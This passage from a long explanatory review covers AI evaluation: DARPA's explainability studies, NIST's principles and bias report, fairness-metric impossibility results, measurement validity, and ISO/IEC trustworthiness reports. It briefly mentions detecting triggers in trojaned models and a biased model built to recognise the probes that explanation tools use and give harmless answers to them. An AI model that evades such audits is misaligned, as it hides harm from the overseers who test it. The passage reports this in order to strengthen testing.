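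Hoffman and colleagues suggested measuring task performance by counting successes, timing people, or counting how many practice cases users need to reach a set standard. Counting practice cases would allow a rough comparison between systems built for different jobs. Someone still has to set the standard for each job, since a 90% success rate would be poor for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but extraordinary for one who operates on spines. Hoffman and colleagues call such a threshold a "metric" and conclude that "Metrics come from policy." NIST had reached much the same position with its robot tests, which have no pass mark.

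### Describing an agent and predicting it

Oregon State University ran one of the programme's most informative experiments. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people who had never studied AI and taught them a simple war game. An AI agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and each turn it had to attack something in one of them. The agent had learned to play by trial and error over 30,000 games.

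The agent estimates the future points it will get from each possible attack and picks the highest total. Anderson and colleagues had trained it to estimate six kinds of points separately, such as points for damaging enemy forts and penalties for harming friendly towns. For a situation *s* and an action *a*, the total is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the agent estimates that attacking a fort would bring 120 points for damage to the enemy and −30 for harm to friends, while attacking a tank would bring 50 and −5. The totals are 90 and 45, so the agent attacks the fort. One kind of explanation, reward bars, showed these components as a bar chart. The other, saliency maps, showed which objects mattered most to the estimates. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and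 measured how much the estimates moved.

The bars show the numbers the agent adds up, so they are faithful by construction, and the experiment could focus on how explanations affect people. One group saw the bars, another saw the maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the move and any explanation their group received. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions with a rubric that gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, plus small bonuses and deductions.

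People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (*p* = 0.005, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one of 200 experiments). Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a flaw in the agent: it predicted penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies.

But no group got better at predicting the agent's decisions over the session. When the agent did something counterintuitive, every group did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. Some participants complained of too much information, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

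The people who described the agent best were not reliably the best at predicting what it would do, although both tasks are standard tests of a mental model. A tester who collected only the descriptions would have recommended showing users all the explanations. Anderson and colleagues concluded that no single type of explanation suits every situation or person, and warned that their results might not hold for more complex games.

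### Spotting wrong answers

SRI International's team studied a system that answers questions about photographs, such as "What is the man doing?" Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) divided 90 participants into six groups of 15 for *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. In each trial, participants saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. They then saw the right answer and the system's five most likely answers.

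The control group made its predictions without any explanation. The others first saw heat maps of the regions the model had weighted most, outlines of important objects, written descriptions, or a combination of these. One group could also redraw the heat map and see how the system's answer changed.

Across 10,513 trials, the groups given explanations predicted the system's success more accurately than the control group. The gain was statistically significant only when the system's answer was wrong. This is useful because users most need help when they are about to accept a mistake.

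There are two reasons for caution, though. First, the 15 people in the control group completed 4,124 trials, about 275 each. Trials by the same person are not independent, but the significance test appears to have treated them as if they were. Second, people who merely become more sceptical will also spot more wrong answers, whatever they have learned about the system.

Some explanations may also not have accurately reflected how the model reached its answers. The version of the model that produced the object heat maps used a different image-processing network from the version that answered the questions. The outlines and descriptions drew on labels that people had written for the photographs, and the system did not have those labels when it answered. Participants may therefore have learned more about the picture than about the model.

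*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) described an earlier experiment on the same kind of task. It reported that people could predict a system's answers and failures better than chance, and that they improved with practice on the system. However, the existing types of explanation did not improve their predictions. The two studies used different explanations and procedures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to claim that explanations in general help people predict a model.

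### Teaching people to use explanations

After the tank game, the Oregon State researchers suspected that the agent was hard to explain because it had no model of its world and never planned ahead. They built a new agent that predicts what each move will lead to in a game based on StarCraft II, and displayed its predictions as a branching tree. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues compared two groups of 11 people in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. Those who saw the planning tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from those who saw an agent without a tree.

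The researchers then noticed that participants were struggling to work out how to use the explanations, so they adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. Participants first write down what they think the agent should do. They then record what it did, why it did it, and whether they would change anything about its decision.

To test this procedure, Dodge and colleagues asked people to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the rest. They also found a significantly larger share of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of the problems they reported were real.

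Unlike most studies of explanations, this one had known correct answers. The task was close to a real job, since an organisation considering an AI system would want to find its flaws first. But because both groups had explanations, the study shows only the value of the review. A group that followed the review without explanations would have shown how much the explanations added.

### What DARPA learned from 12,700 participants

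In his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek of DARPA counts 12,700 participants across the programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through an experiment on their own, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

The slides list these lessons:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that don't.
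- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting them can make people perform worse.
- Measures can change over time.
- Letting users give a system advice increases their trust well beyond what explanations achieve.

The 12,700 participants were spread across many experiments on different systems, so the total doesn't give the precision of a single study of that size. The best-supported benefit, that people prefer to have explanations, may also be the least important, because people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them. The lessons about performance all come with conditions, which fits the experiments at Oregon State and SRI.

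Understanding how an AI system behaves does not ensure that people do their own task well. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example images to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition. Measuring only how well they predicted the algorithm would have overstated how useful the explanations were for diagnosis.

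Turek also reported successes on tasks with clearer right answers. The University of California, Berkeley used explanation techniques to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same evidence as in training. This raised its accuracy on bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%, so explainability doesn't always reduce accuracy. A tool from Carnegie Mellon University helped people look for triggers in the trojaned models from IARPA's TrojAI series. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

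### NIST's four principles

NIST's 2019 plan listed explainability among the subjects that needed more research before anyone wrote a standard. A year later, NIST proposed basic requirements in a draft by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The draft appeared on 18 August, according to National Law Review's *NIST Publishes Proposed Principles for “Explainable” AI Systems* (2020). NIST's team also planned to develop measurement methods and eventually a "metrologist's guide to AI systems", according to its call for comments, reprinted in the Los Alamos Daily Post.

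The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021; NISTIR 8312), followed in September 2021. It discusses a system that identifies birds in photographs, which can serve to illustrate all four principles:

| Principle | What NIST asks for | How a bird classifier could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process | It answers "cardinal" and nothing else |
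| Meaningful | The intended audience understands the explanation | It gives a schoolchild a list of 2,000 numbers |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output | It cites the bird's red feathers but relied on the snow in the background |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | It names a species when the photograph shows an apple |

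Explanation accuracy is separate from answer accuracy. If a classifier labels a robin a cardinal because of its red breast and gives that as the reason, the answer is wrong but the explanation is accurate. If it identifies a real cardinal by the snow but cites the bird's feathers as the reason, the explanation is false even though the answer is right, and the classifier may fail in summer, when there is no snow.

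The principles can also conflict. One example is an American weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It explains very little about why forecasters issued it, but more detail would make it slower to read and harder for some people to understand. Phillips and colleagues let the amount of detail an accurate explanation needs vary by application, which is sensible advice for designers but leaves testers with no fixed requirement to check.

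NIST took comments on the draft until 15 October 2020, as Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020) reported. NIST's list of respondents includes employees of the software company Workday and of Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research site. Phillips and colleagues say the comments and a public workshop helped shape the final version.

The treatment of explanation types changed between the draft and the final paper. Both abstracts mention five categories, but the body of the final paper doesn't list them, so the mention in its abstract is probably left over from the draft. The final paper instead classifies explanations by their purpose and by their style, which covers the level of detail, the format and how far the user can ask questions. It also has a section on risks, such as many separate explanations together revealing a company's trade secrets.

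### People as a baseline

Phillips and colleagues also asked whether people meet the four principles when they explain their own decisions. They reviewed the psychological literature and concluded that people do so only to a limited extent.

People can explain their decisions, but doing so sometimes makes those decisions worse. Experts often work partly by habit, and having to put their reasoning into words can interfere with it. Their explanations also may not be meaningful to others. Research found that most of the ways forensic scientists present evidence mislead or confuse jurors.

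The most striking evidence is on accuracy. In experiments on choice blindness, people give reasons for choices they never made. People also misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone. On knowledge limits, most people are poor at judging their ability relative to others, although they can often tell when a particular answer of theirs is likely to be wrong.

The evidence that people have poor insight into their own decisions is a fair warning against demanding explanations from AI that no doctor or judge can give. It works less well as the benchmark that Phillips and colleagues say it provides, because the studies involved different tasks and don't produce a single score to compare a machine with. It also doesn't settle what to require of machines, because a tester can rerun a bird classifier a thousand times with small changes to the photograph, which nobody can do with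 a judge.

### What it would take to test each principle

The explanation principle is easy to test because it requires little. Phillips and colleagues deliberately attached no measure of quality to it, so a classifier that always printed "because of its appearance" might pass. A useful test would have to specify what counts as evidence and which question the explanation must answer, such as why a bird was classified as a cardinal and not a robin.

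Testing whether an explanation is meaningful requires a defined audience, task and pass mark. Phillips and colleagues describe several methods, including asking people to predict the system's output or how it would change if the input changed. Suppose birdwatchers correctly predict 55% of a classifier's answers without explanations and 70% with them. The gain of 15 percentage points applies to those birdwatchers and that classifier, and schoolchildren would have to be tested separately.

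Explanation accuracy requires experiments on the model. If the classifier credits the red feathers, a tester can blank them out and see whether its confidence falls. Here are invented results for two classifiers that both start with 95% confidence in "cardinal" and both cite the feathers:

| What the tester blanks out | Classifier 1's confidence | Classifier 2's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Red feathers | 30% | 93% |
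| Snow in the background | 92% | 25% |
| A random patch of the same size | 91% | 92% |

Only the first classifier's explanation holds up. But confidence may fall just because a picture of a bird with a patch blacked out looks unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers therefore retrain the model on the altered pictures before measuring it again, although they are then testing a different model.

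Different tests of fidelity also produce different results. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks explanation methods on many measures, and one method came first on one measure of faithfulness and 16th on another. A vendor free to choose the measure could therefore pick one that favors its own method.

A dishonest developer can also design a model to fool explanation tools. Many of these tools feed a model slightly altered inputs and measure how its answers change. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a biased model recognised such inputs and gave harmless answers to them, so the tool did not reveal the bias. A fixed test is weak evidence if the developer knows how it works, as with defences against adversarial examples.

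Knowledge limits may be the easiest of the demanding principles to test, since the right answer for a photograph of an apple is that it shows no bird. Phillips and colleagues found little work on evaluating this principle and left it out of their review of methods. A simple test could use 1,000 clear bird photographs and 200 pictures without birds. If the classifier declined to name a species for 180 of the 200 and for 50 of the 1,000, it would have correctly rejected 90% of the unsuitable pictures and wrongly rejected 5% of the good ones. A stricter threshold would raise both figures. Choosing the 200 pictures would be hard, because the range of things that are not birds is unlimited.

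### Measures since the programme

Researchers have not agreed on a standard metric for explanations. In 2021, *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* found that inventors had tested their metrics only on very specific applications, and that metrics that use human subjects can be expensive and hard to reproduce. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from Georgia Tech, still called standardised metrics and experimental protocols "critically needed", and noted that very few earlier studies had tested explanations on people. Standards bodies have begun to work on the subject, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a German specification from April 2023, DIN SPEC 92001-3.

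It also remains unclear how often explanations improve people's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues warned in the title of a 2020 paper, cited in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, that "proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading". Predicting an AI system's answer is a proxy task, and satisfaction and trust ratings are subjective measures, so the warning applies to much of DARPA's evidence. Some researchers now want to abandon the approach. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for "an overdue paradigm shift" in its subtitle and cites a paper on the "false hope" of current methods in health care.

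Other researchers are trying to fix the measures. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the tank game, warn that the usual ways of scoring people's predictions can mislead. If an agent values its four possible moves at 90, 88, 20 and 5 points, it picks the first. A person who predicts the 88-point move has understood the agent far better than one who predicts the 5-point move, but a count of correct predictions scores both zero. Hamid and colleagues tried a measure called Loss in Value, which, judging by its name, would give the first person a loss of 2 points and the second a loss of 85. They used it in a study of 69 people to find out whom the explanations served well, whom they did not, and when.

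## Bias beyond face recognition: NIST's 2020 workshop and competing definitions of fairness

Researchers have many ways to score bias, some of which contradict each other, whereas they have no agreed score for a good explanation. NIST knew the correct answers in its 2019 face recognition test, but no such set of answers exists for software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a patient needs extra care. A tester has to decide what counts as the right answer and which errors to compare, and people disagree about both.

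### A workshop to define the word

On 18 August 2020 NIST held an online workshop to reach "a shared understanding of bias in AI". Scientists, engineers, psychologists and lawyers took part, according to the news site FedScoop (2020). NIST's *Bias in AI Workshop* (2020) lists two panels, each followed by group discussions. The first, on biased data, included Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, and Andrew Burt, a lawyer who later co-wrote NIST's report on the subject. The second, on bias in modelling, was titled "Algorithmic bias is in the question, not the answer" and included Abigail Jacobs, a computational social scientist at the University of Michigan. Chouldechova and Jacobs had each published an earlier argument that helps explain why NIST could not simply pick a metric.

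NIST had asked everyone who registered to define bias in AI. Its *Pre-workshop brief* (2020) reports that they broadly agreed on why bias mattered but were less consistent on what it was or how to measure it. Agreement was also limited on whether bias in data and bias in algorithms overlap. Elham Tabassi, who opened the workshop for NIST, had told Federal News Network beforehand that people often use the same term, such as "bias", to mean different things.

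An advertising study that NIST later cited shows how hard it is to separate bias in the data from bias in the design. An advertiser wanted to promote careers in science and engineering to both women and men, but over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement. Women make more household purchases, so advertisers pay more to reach them. The software was minimising cost and had no instruction to prefer men. People could blame either the prices it learned from or the goal its designers gave it.

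### Special Publication 1270

Tabassi hoped to publish the workshop's results by early February 2021, but the draft report came out in June. The draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), drew on the workshop notes and a review of 313 articles, books and reports. It defined 37 kinds of bias and sorted the ways bias can arise into three stages: before design, during design and development, and after deployment. Schwartz and colleagues rejected the practice of dealing with bias one application at a time, which they thought would be hard to scale.

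One example is GRADE, software that a university used to assess applicants for doctoral study. Its developers had no record of which applicants were good, which can't be known until a student enrolls, so they trained it on past admissions decisions. GRADE learned to imitate the admissions officers, and even a perfect imitation could repeat any prejudices they had.

The final version, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three categories of bias. The last column applies them to an invented program that scores job applicants:

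| Category | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | The rules and habits of institutions, with or without conscious prejudice | The company has always promoted people who can work late, which few parents can |
| Statistical and computational | Data or methods that don't represent the people the system judges | The training data come only from head office |
| Human | Systematic errors in how people think, alone or in groups | A recruiter sees a low score and doesn't read the application |

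Most attempts to fix bias deal only with the statistical kind. Adding data from the company's other offices would help with that, but would leave the promotion policy and the recruiter unchanged. The categories are useful for finding causes, but they don't give a tester anything to count, and they overlap, because the promotion policy also shapes the training data. Apostol Vassilev of NIST told FedScoop that it was an open question whether the biases of people and machines "attenuate each other or amplify each other". This gap is serious because many organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch the machine's mistakes.

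NIST did not adopt a fairness metric. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that fairness "cannot be reduced to a concise mathematical definition", partly because it depends on the application and some proposed metrics are mutually exclusive.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

Much of the argument about these metrics concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the American justice system. It combines a defendant's criminal record, associates, drug involvement and early delinquency into a recidivism risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same probability of recidivism for both groups.

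Both claims can be true at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, demonstrated that criteria like these cannot all hold when recidivism is more common in one group than in the other. The argument needs four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of defendants who have a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk defendants who have a new arrest.
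- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defendants with a new arrest whom the tool had rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of defendants without a new arrest whom the tool had rated high risk.

In a group of *N* defendants, *pN* have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all its flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of defendants without a new arrest, gives the identity in the paper's first version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016):

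FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 defendants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Defendants with a new arrest | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
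| Defendants without a new arrest | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, 80% of defendants rated high-risk are arrested again, which meets Northpointe's definition of fairness. But among defendants who are not arrested again, those in group A are four times as likely as those in the other group to have been rated high-risk, which is ProPublica's complaint. If judges detain defendants rated high-risk, the burden falls mainly on group A.

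The tool's designers could equalise a different pair of measures, with these results:

| Equal in both groups | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV (80%) and FNR (20%) | FPR | 20% | 5% |
| PPV (80%) and FPR (5%) | FNR | 80% | 20% |
| FPR (20%) and FNR (20%) | PPV | 80% | 50% |

In the second row, the tool misses 400 of the 500 defendants in group A who have a new arrest. In the third, a high-risk rating is right four times out of five for group A but only half the time for group B. A blog post, *two out of three fairness criteria can be satisfied* (2017), works through a similar trade-off for a calibrated score. Equalising the false positive rates leaves false negative rates of 8.6% and 20%.

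### The general theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, 30% have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
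2. Balance for the negative class: people without a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The core of the reasoning is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people with a new arrest and *y* the average score of people without one. Then

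*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, which gives *y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, *y* must equal both 1 − *x* and a quarter of 1 − *x*. This is possible only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means everyone with a new arrest scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem holds however the scores are computed, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software.

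### What the results leave open

Neither result establishes which kind of fairness to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one. An improvement for one group also need not hurt another. If the tool in the example improved to a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4, although the ratio would still be four to one.

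Defenders of tools like COMPAS argue that unequal results reflect real differences between the groups, and that it would be absurd to call a perfectly accurate tool unfair. This is a good argument against requiring the same share of high-risk ratings in each group, since a perfect tool would fail that requirement whenever base rates differed, but not against requiring equal false positive rates, since a perfect tool would produce no false positives in either group.

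Defenders have a stronger point about calibration. If a score of 7 means a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group. Critics reply that calibration does little to help defendants who stay out of trouble but are still rated high risk more often because of the group they belong to.

Critics also question the base rates. COMPAS counts recidivism as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Suppose that half the people in each group commit another crime, but the police arrest all of them in group A and only 40% in group B. The arrest records would then show base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the example, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The theorem would still be correct about arrests, but it would not bear on the fairness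 of predicting crime. But better records would not always remove the conflict, because base rates differ for many things people want to predict, including diseases that doctors can diagnose reliably.

### Fairness as a measurement problem

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) interpreted the dispute over COMPAS as a disagreement about values that both sides had expressed as mathematics. Equal error rates and equal predictive value measure different ideas of fairness, so more statistics cannot show which is better. Jacobs and Wallach worried that the mathematics hides the choice between them from the people that choice affects most.

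They borrowed their tools from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Researchers call such a thing a construct and infer it from something observable, often a single proxy, through a set of assumptions called a measurement model. Someone who uses income as a proxy for social class, for example, assumes that the two rise and fall together and will misjudge an artist who has inherited a fortune but earns little.

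Testing those assumptions means checking reliability and validity. Reliability is whether similar inputs give similar outputs. One New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teachers don't change that much in a year, so the score was probably measuring something other than effectiveness. Validity is whether the score means what people take it to mean. Jacobs and Wallach regard it as a matter of degree.

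They applied these ideas to a risk score that American health care providers use to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. The providers want to find the patients who would benefit most. The models assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and many also assume that the greatest needs produce the greatest costs. So the software predicts costs. Obermeyer and colleagues had examined one such model, and Jacobs and Wallach used their findings. In this table, the entries for reliability, convergent validity and hypothesis validity suggest checks that a tester could make:

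| Check | What the tester asks | The care-cost score |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Is the score stable if the patient's needs are? | Score patients twice, some months apart, when their health hasn't changed |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Mostly, since very ill people tend to cost a lot |
| Content validity | Does the score cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because costs also depend on access to care |
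| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, validated measures? | Compare it with doctors' assessments, not with another score based on costs |
| Discriminant validity | Is it picking up a different construct? | Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, which is surprising given how much worse Black Americans' health is |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the model didn't use? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy |
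| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | See whether patients with more chronic illnesses score higher, within each racial group |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | It widens existing gaps in health |

Content validity requires the tester to say which understanding of a disputed construct the score uses, include only what bears on it, and combine those things correctly. The care-cost score fails the second requirement. Of two patients with equally severe diabetes, one might see a specialist every month at $10,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work and costs $3,000. A model could predict both figures to the dollar and still rank the second patient far too low. It would also pass a test of accuracy on new patients, the usual check in machine learning.

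Consequential validity is the most debatable of the eight checks. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who measures people's standing height to place a counter, which someone in a wheelchair then can't use. The measurement was accurate, and it seems more natural to say that the designer misused it. Jacobs and Wallach would answer that by choosing to measure standing height, the designer had already made an assumption about who uses kitchens. Either way, someone has to check for such problems, and that matters more than whether they are called invalidity or misuse.

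A greater limitation is that the framework sets no threshold for when a measure is good enough, so two testers could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether to use the score. Applying it also takes time, as Jacobs and Wallach concede. But it shows where a measure goes wrong, and here it suggests a fix, predicting some measure of health instead of cost.

### One metric or many?

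Joseph Bayana, who commented on NIST's 2021 draft, asked what was stopping NIST and other bodies from setting up "direct measures" of AI and its data. Such measures could help buyers, who can't compare products if every vendor chooses its own fairness metric. The draft also called for ways of reducing bias that work in any industry.

American employment law has had a common measure of adverse impact for decades. Under federal guidelines, agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a company hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

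Even this simple rule needs interpretation. Hiring 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women gives the same ratio, but the difference could easily be chance. With 100,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50% and 49%, chance is a very unlikely explanation, yet the ratio of 0.98 easily passes. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance, and Schwartz and colleagues report that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must also show that the gap is large. Comparing groups can also miss discrimination against disabled people. A timed video interview might produce equal average scores for disabled and non-disabled applicants and still exclude a disabled applicant who can't speak quickly.

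The argument for metrics that suit each use is that the same error does different harm depending on the use. A false positive from a bail tool may put someone in jail, while one from the care-cost score gives someone extra help. Equal false positive rates could therefore be essential for the first and nearly irrelevant for the second. Reva Schwartz, who led NIST's work on bias, said "Context is everything" in RTInsights' *NIST*. NIST's next project followed that view. NCCoE (2022), the bulletin of NIST's cybersecurity centre, announced a trial of its approach in credit decisions, with hiring and school admissions as possible later subjects.

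The two positions can be reconciled because a common way of reporting doesn't require a common definition of fairness. If vendors had to publish, for each group, the numbers of correct and incorrect high-risk and low-risk ratings, anyone could calculate all the error rates in this section from those four counts. A court and a hospital could then apply different tests to the same kind of table. The table would not show whether the label used to judge the ratings, such as a new arrest, measures the right thing.

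### Validity in newer AI tests, and NIST's guidance today

Researchers have since used Jacobs and Wallach's framework well beyond fairness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade the output of other models. Developers often defend these AI judges by showing that their grades match human ones, as one of TREC's 2026 tracks does for relevance labels. In the framework's terms, such a match is evidence of convergent validity, and it is only as good as the human grades. An AI judge and a tired human might agree because both give longer answers higher grades.

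*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends the argument to tests of AI agents, where several automated steps separate the agent's work from the published score. It proposes a model of how failures of validity compound from one step to the next, and cites evidence from Meimandi and colleagues that such tests fail to support the productivity claims people base on them. It notes that construct validity has still received limited attention in AI evaluation, seven years after Jacobs and Wallach's paper.

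In NIST Special Publication 1270, published in 2022, Schwartz and colleagues asked that development teams be able to demonstrate that a system measures the concept it is meant to measure. Their guidance is voluntary, and they set no procedure for the demonstration. NIST's *AI Research* page describes the report as a first step. In May 2026 NIST still listed it, with a note that people should read it alongside the agency's later AI publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework. The report also recommends attention to diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that build AI, a subject NIST now plans to remove from the framework.

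## International committees: ISO/IEC's first reports on trustworthy AI

A company that sells hiring software in ten countries may have to test it ten times if each country defines bias differently. International standards can reduce that duplication. Most international AI standards come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC set up in 2017 under their joint committee on information technology.

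### How SC 42 works

The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by its national standards body. Participating members vote, while observers can only follow the work and comment. Early slides from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 list 22 participating members, including the United States and China, and 14 observers. By December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers. ANSI, the American member, runs the secretariat, which circulates drafts and organises votes. ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022) gives a total of 52 national bodies and reports that up to 250 people attended virtual meetings.

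Experts nominated by the national bodies write the documents in working groups. There are groups for foundational standards, big data and trustworthiness, among other subjects. An international standard normally passes through six stages:

1. Proposal: the participating members vote on whether to start, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. Working draft: a working group writes the text.
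3. Committee draft: the national bodies comment, and the group revises the text until the committee reaches consensus.
4. Enquiry draft: all the national bodies in ISO and IEC may vote and comment.
5. Final draft: they vote yes or no, unless the enquiry draft needed no technical changes.
6. Publication.

To pass the enquiry vote, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If the only voters were 31 participating members, eight opponents could block a draft that the other 23 supported.

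A technical report is easier to approve than a standard, because it needs only a simple majority of the participating members. A standard usually sets requirements, marked with the word "shall", such as "the tester shall report the false positive rate for each group". A technical report may explain what a false positive rate is and why a tester might report it, but it can't require anyone to do so, which means a vendor can't comply with it as it could with a standard. ISO/IEC 19795-10, on demographic differences in biometric systems, is a standard, but SC 42's first three documents on trustworthiness were all technical reports.

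### TR 24028: an overview of trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's first report on trustworthy AI, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028), appeared in May 2020. It was partly a survey to help standards committees find gaps to fill. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the text unchanged under the same title in 2022.

TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It defines trust separately, as a user's or other stakeholder's confidence that a system will behave as intended. Requiring verification is useful because it means a vendor's assurance is not enough. But the definition makes trustworthiness depend on stakeholders' expectations, which may differ. A landlord may expect tenant-screening software to reject anyone who might miss a payment, while applicants expect it not to reject them for a debt they have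 already paid off.

The definition comes with twelve example characteristics, including reliability, security, privacy, safety, accountability and transparency. Accuracy, explainability and fairness are not among them, although the report discusses all three elsewhere. NIST's plan from the previous year had named accuracy and explainability but moved privacy to another table.

TR 24028 describes many possible measurements. For explanations it suggests three checks:

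- Continuity: similar inputs should get similar explanations.
- Consistency: if someone changes the model so that a feature matters more, the explanation should not give that feature less weight.
- Selectivity: removing the features that the explanation ranks highest should change the output sharply.

The third is the same idea as blanking out a cardinal's red feathers to see whether a bird classifier becomes less confident.

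The report suggests measuring a robot's predictability by asking people to predict what it will do, timing how quickly they work out its intention, or recording how long they look at it. The last measure assumes that people look longer at an unpredictable robot. They may also look longer because the robot is new to them, so the measure's construct validity is doubtful.

The report places "levels of trustworthiness" outside its scope. It proposes that an AI system should drive a car or treat patients only if there is evidence that it performs no worse than a person. Testers could show this, it suggests, by comparing the system's statistics with a threshold. It doesn't say what the threshold should be, or whether the person is an average driver or a careful one. It concludes that quantifiable measurements of quality that could help build trust in AI are "yet to be established".

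### TR 24029-1: robustness

The second report, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet that definition literally, since a camera-based system, for example, can't recognise anything when its camera is covered. In practice, the report calls for testers to set narrower goals. It describes "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as too vague, because a network might meet that goal completely or not at all, depending on the input.

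It sorts the methods of assessment into three groups. Here they are with invented results for a model that reads traffic signs:

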